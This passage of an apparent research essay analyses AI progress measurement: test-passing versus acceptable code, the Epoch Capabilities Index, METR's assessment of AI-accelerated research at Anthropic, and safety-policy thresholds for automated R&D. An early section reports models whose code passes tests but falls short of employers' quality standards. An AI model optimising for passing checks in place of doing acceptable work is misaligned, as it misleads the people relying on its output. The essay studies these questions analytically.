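| Model | Passes the tests | Also meets the quality standard | Share of passes that do |
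|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |

The share of test-passing solutions that were acceptable was the same for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so test scores alone would have given the right rate of improvement between them. Test scores would have been badly misleading for comparing companies, since GPT-5.5 passed the most tests and produced the fewest acceptable solutions. METR had also found GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on how recent they are, though two models from one company are weak evidence of a trend.

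There is no good evidence yet that the gap between passing tests and doing acceptable work is closing. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI had tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for employees. Those tasks differ from patching open-source software, but the results suggest that newer models still often produce work that passes a test but that an employer would not accept.

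### When a plateau counts as evidence

A flat score is evidence of levelling off if the remaining failures are the agent's mistakes rather than faults in the benchmark, scores on a harder test of the same ability are also rising more slowly, and the slowdown has lasted too long to be chance.

The first condition requires an audit. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish one, plus any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on only the tasks that pass the audit. If the score is flat on the full benchmark but still rising on those tasks, faulty tests are the likely cause.

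The second condition requires testing old and new models with the same agent software and budget. Otherwise, a better set-up could raise the new models' scores even if the models themselves had stopped improving.

How long a score must stay flat before it suggests a slowdown depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark. Suppose the best model solves half of a 100-task benchmark, and the odds of success have been growing fourfold a year. If that continued, the score would reach about 59 per cent after three months and 67 per cent after six. Chance alone can easily produce a 9-point difference between two models on a test that small, but it is unlikely to produce a 17-point difference. Six months without a gain would therefore be some evidence of a slowdown, provided companies had released new models in that time.

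SWE-bench Verified did not meet these conditions in early 2026, because many of the failures came from faulty tests and scores on SWE-bench Pro had more than doubled since its release. FrontierCode 2.0 is too new to judge. If its best score is still near 49 per cent in summer 2027, after several new models and an outside audit, and progress on other hard tests has also slowed, that would be a serious sign that coding ability is levelling off.

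## Whether overall AI progress has sped up, and why

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, which makes it less sensitive to any one faulty or worn-out benchmark. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which also covers models it has not released. The ECI began rising faster in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. AECI began rising faster in late 2025, and METR, which had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, thinks AI is now the main reason for the faster pace.

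### One scale for many benchmarks

Averaging raw scores would not work, because few models have taken all the same tests and 60 per cent on one test may be worth more than 90 on another. Epoch AI instead assumes that every model has a level of ability and every benchmark a level of difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built along similar lines:

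chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve to get its time horizons, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to do it, whereas here the difficulty comes from the models' own results.

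Suppose *a* is 1 for two tests. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy test. A newer one scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 50 per cent on the hard one, and the newest scores 88 per cent on the hard test. The formula puts each model 2 units above the one before, so the newest is 4 units above the oldest, although those two never took the same test. If the middle model had seen answers to the easy test in training, its lead over the old model would be too large, and so would the newest model's.

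Epoch AI sets the ECI scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 160 isn't a meaningful percentage better than 150. The number of points gained per year is meaningful, and a change in it would indicate a change in the pace of progress.

### The break in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity by a fixed date. Because a flexible curve can always fit past data, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only and scored its predictions for the next six months. It then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

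Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI since the first ones came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

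This result is solid evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the shape of the change. Several curves that keep bending upwards predicted almost as well as the two straight lines, so the test could not rule out a continuing acceleration. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML may have shown no break because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other, including longer computation on each answer and heavier reinforcement learning.

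The record published ECI score rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate barely changed even though agents took over most of the coding at the leading laboratories during the second period. This is what a one-time speed-up would look like, although agents may have prevented a slowdown as new ideas got harder to find.

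### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public scores leave out the models that a company's own researchers use. METR went beyond public scores in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, by interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

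METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence Anthropic could publish is the AECI score, which since October 2025 has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. Anthropic would then have made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

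The interval covers only random error in one version of the analysis. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is hardly an acceleration. Including models from all developers gave a lower estimate of 1.4, for which METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparing their scores misleading.

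Epoch AI's public scores show how much the choice of dates matters. Calculations from these scores are cruder than METR's because each uses only two points, taken from Anthropic's leading models at the time.

| Models compared | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2024 to February 2025 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February to September 2025 | 8.6 |
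| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | September 2025 to July 2026 | 18.0 |

The speed-up relative to the whole earlier period is a factor of 1.7 if the series ends with Fable 5, and 1.4 if it ends with Opus 5 six weeks later. Relative to only the slow months of 2025, it is 2.6 if the series ends with Fable 5. Relative to the fast year before those months, it is less than 1.2 if the series ends with Opus 5. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high, and the second row of the table suggests that this is a real possibility.

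Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress has sped up. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times, in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The reader who redrew the graph found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits. That pattern is weaker evidence of compounding than a doubled growth rate would be.

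Saturation adds uncertainty in both directions. As models reach the top scores on more tests, the index depends on the few harder ones left, and a model that happens to do well on those can be mistaken for a new trend. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because it does not know how closely these scores track broader real-world ability.

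### More chips, better training or AI researchers

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw figures for training compute in each part of the process, including reinforcement learning, and growth fast enough to explain the acceleration would be hard to miss in the company's records. A rough calculation uses the example from the start, in which compute grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. At double that pace, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 144-fold. If algorithms still contributed only a factor of three, training compute would have had to grow 48-fold in a year instead of fourfold.

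METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Most of AI's effect would therefore have to come from making people faster.

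One rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with something OpenAI had done earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast when large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning arrived, and they dominated the record scores for a while. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may be the same speed-up a year late.

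This explains why the overall frontier has moved at about the same rate since 2024 while Anthropic sped up, which is puzzling on METR's account. A total and its parts can behave differently. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes the reverse case in revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a bigger part of the total, the total's growth would have sped up even if neither company's had.

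Nostalgebraist's explanation does not fit the timing well, since Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 and then had its slowest months. Perhaps the company did not scale up the training until later. METR could check the explanation because it saw the data on reinforcement learning, and it still attributed most of the current pace to AI. But METR also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025, so nostalgebraist may be right about how the acceleration began. Anthropic's pace should now hold steady or fall back if better training methods explain the whole change, and rise again if AI is the cause and keeps improving.

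Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted them. The company had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to a table in METR's assessment, the redacted material includes forecasts, details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates would have been the best public evidence on the feedback loop.

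The redacted evidence may not be decisive. METR, which saw far more of it than readers can, says much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite unsure how to put it together.

### Anthropic's threshold

The dispute over whether the factor is 1.7 or 2 matters in practice because a doubling is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The second is that the speedup is plausibly caused by AI automating the research rather than by faster growth in compute or other inputs.

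A threshold based on speed addresses one of METR's earlier objections. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR said the company's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly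 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it.

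The two conditions are open to interpretation. METR compared the recent pace with an average over nineteen months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which would be harder to double. Public scores rose at 15.5 points a year during the fast year that ended with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic would need 31 points a year to double that. Other terms make the threshold easier to meet, because the policy covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has measured, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause. No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish a 1.9-fold speedup from a twofold one, so a company that waits for certainty could pass the threshold well before it says so.

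### How much faster researchers would have to be

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues in three steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research.

The first is that algorithms have to supply the growth that compute does not. If effective compute is to grow 144-fold a year and training compute still grows fourfold, algorithmic efficiency must grow 36-fold instead of threefold. That is about 3.3 times the old pace, since 3 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 36. If efficiency was already growing tenfold a year, the same calculation gives 2.6. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. This step holds as long as better algorithms can fully substitute for more compute. If some of them work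 only in larger training runs, efficiency cannot grow that much faster while compute grows at its old rate.

The second step is to work out how much labour the speed-up in algorithms requires. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people, and Cotra gives the two equal weight. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The result depends heavily on that weighting. The table applies the alternative weightings from the discussion of computing power, assuming that the supply of chips for experiments stays on its earlier trend.

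| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed for 2 times faster algorithms | For 2.5 times | For 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Mild complements | 4.5 | 8 | 12 |
| One-third of the weight on labour | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Strict bottleneck | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The third step is that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, maintaining it requires about ten times as much labour.

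Cotra's tenfold estimate may be too low under the assumptions used earlier for the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year and has improved 2.5 times as fast for the past six months, making it 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. With a return to research of 1, research effort must also be 2.3 times higher to compensate for the harder ideas. Labour has to supply the whole increase, and because it has only half the weight in research effort, it must be about five times higher. Multiplying this by the sixfold increase from the second step gives more than 30. If the faster pace began only two months ago, the same calculation gives 11. Cotra's estimate therefore fits either a more recent acceleration or a return to research of about 3.

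A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim. Cotra stresses that it means every researcher gets ten days of work done in one, including the thinking, reading and meetings, which is more than a team ten times as large would achieve, because its members would get in each other's way. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration, and in April one of its writers thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speedup.

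Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report an uplift of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But developers have badly misjudged their own speed before, and the speedup on the tasks people do now can be far higher than the gain in the value of their work. Kwa used the amount of code Anthropic produced in the second quarter to estimate that researchers' output had risen about 2.5-fold. With Cotra's equal weights, that would make algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of all progress, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range.

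Kwa's figure is several months older than METR's and covers little besides coding, so both could be right. If they are, uplift grew about fourfold between spring and October, while Anthropic's staff were using better models every few weeks. If uplift did not grow that much, either AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the same amount of research effort has been producing more progress than before.

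Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates these possibilities by dividing the loop into three links. More capable models increase research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, and the second only a little stronger. A doubling that came mainly from labour would be evidence against compute being a strict bottleneck, though compute could still become one later. If the gains came instead from reinforcement learning being unusually productive, they are evidence about the third link.

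Davidson therefore expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but has changed his view less on whether progress will then keep accelerating. It seems right to separate the two questions, because one doubling cannot show that acceleration will compound. Cotra's subtitle, that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, holds only "if acceleration compounds". Even if staff are right that their uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, the gain is about 7 per cent for each AECI point, less than half the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated is needed for self-sustaining acceleration. That threshold would be lower if research has become as productive as the third link would require. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

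### Who had a stake in the result

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR's assessment came out, and investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself. Tom's Hardware had raised the same objection in June, noting that Anthropic's own automation figures were unaudited and appeared days after it filed to go public. METR's assessment is better evidence than those figures because outsiders saw the underlying data. METR took no payment and accepted only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, although Salvaggio described the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic.

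METR also discloses that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It acknowledges that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

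Anthropic has conflicting interests in how large a speed-up it reports. A higher figure may please investors, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. In August, Anthropic stated more confidently in the public version of its report than in the private one that the speed-up factor was below two. METR also lists possible errors in both directions. AI may be closer to automating the research than it appears, or factors other than AI may account for more of the speed-up. The most serious limitation is that this evidence comes from one company. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is the closest to an industry-wide estimate, and nobody has done a comparable study inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

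### Perplexity as a common yardstick

A measure that every laboratory could calculate in the same way would make such comparisons easier. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten each time would have a perplexity of 10.

Unlike the ECI, perplexity doesn't require a set of tasks that models can finish, and it keeps showing small improvements long after models would have saturated an exam. Labs would still have to agree on which text to use and make sure that no model had trained on it.

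But perplexity would leave out much of what has made recent models more capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finishing a programming task without making it better at predicting text. It is also the most likely cause of the break in 2024, so a perplexity chart might not have shown that break.

Perplexity could be useful alongside the ECI because it could help separate gains in pretraining from gains in later training. If the perplexity of a company's models keeps improving at its old rate while their benchmark scores rise twice as fast, the extra gains probably come from training after pretraining. If both improve faster without faster growth in training compute, the company has found better ways to pretrain its models, and reinforcement learning for reasoning could not explain that improvement in pretraining.
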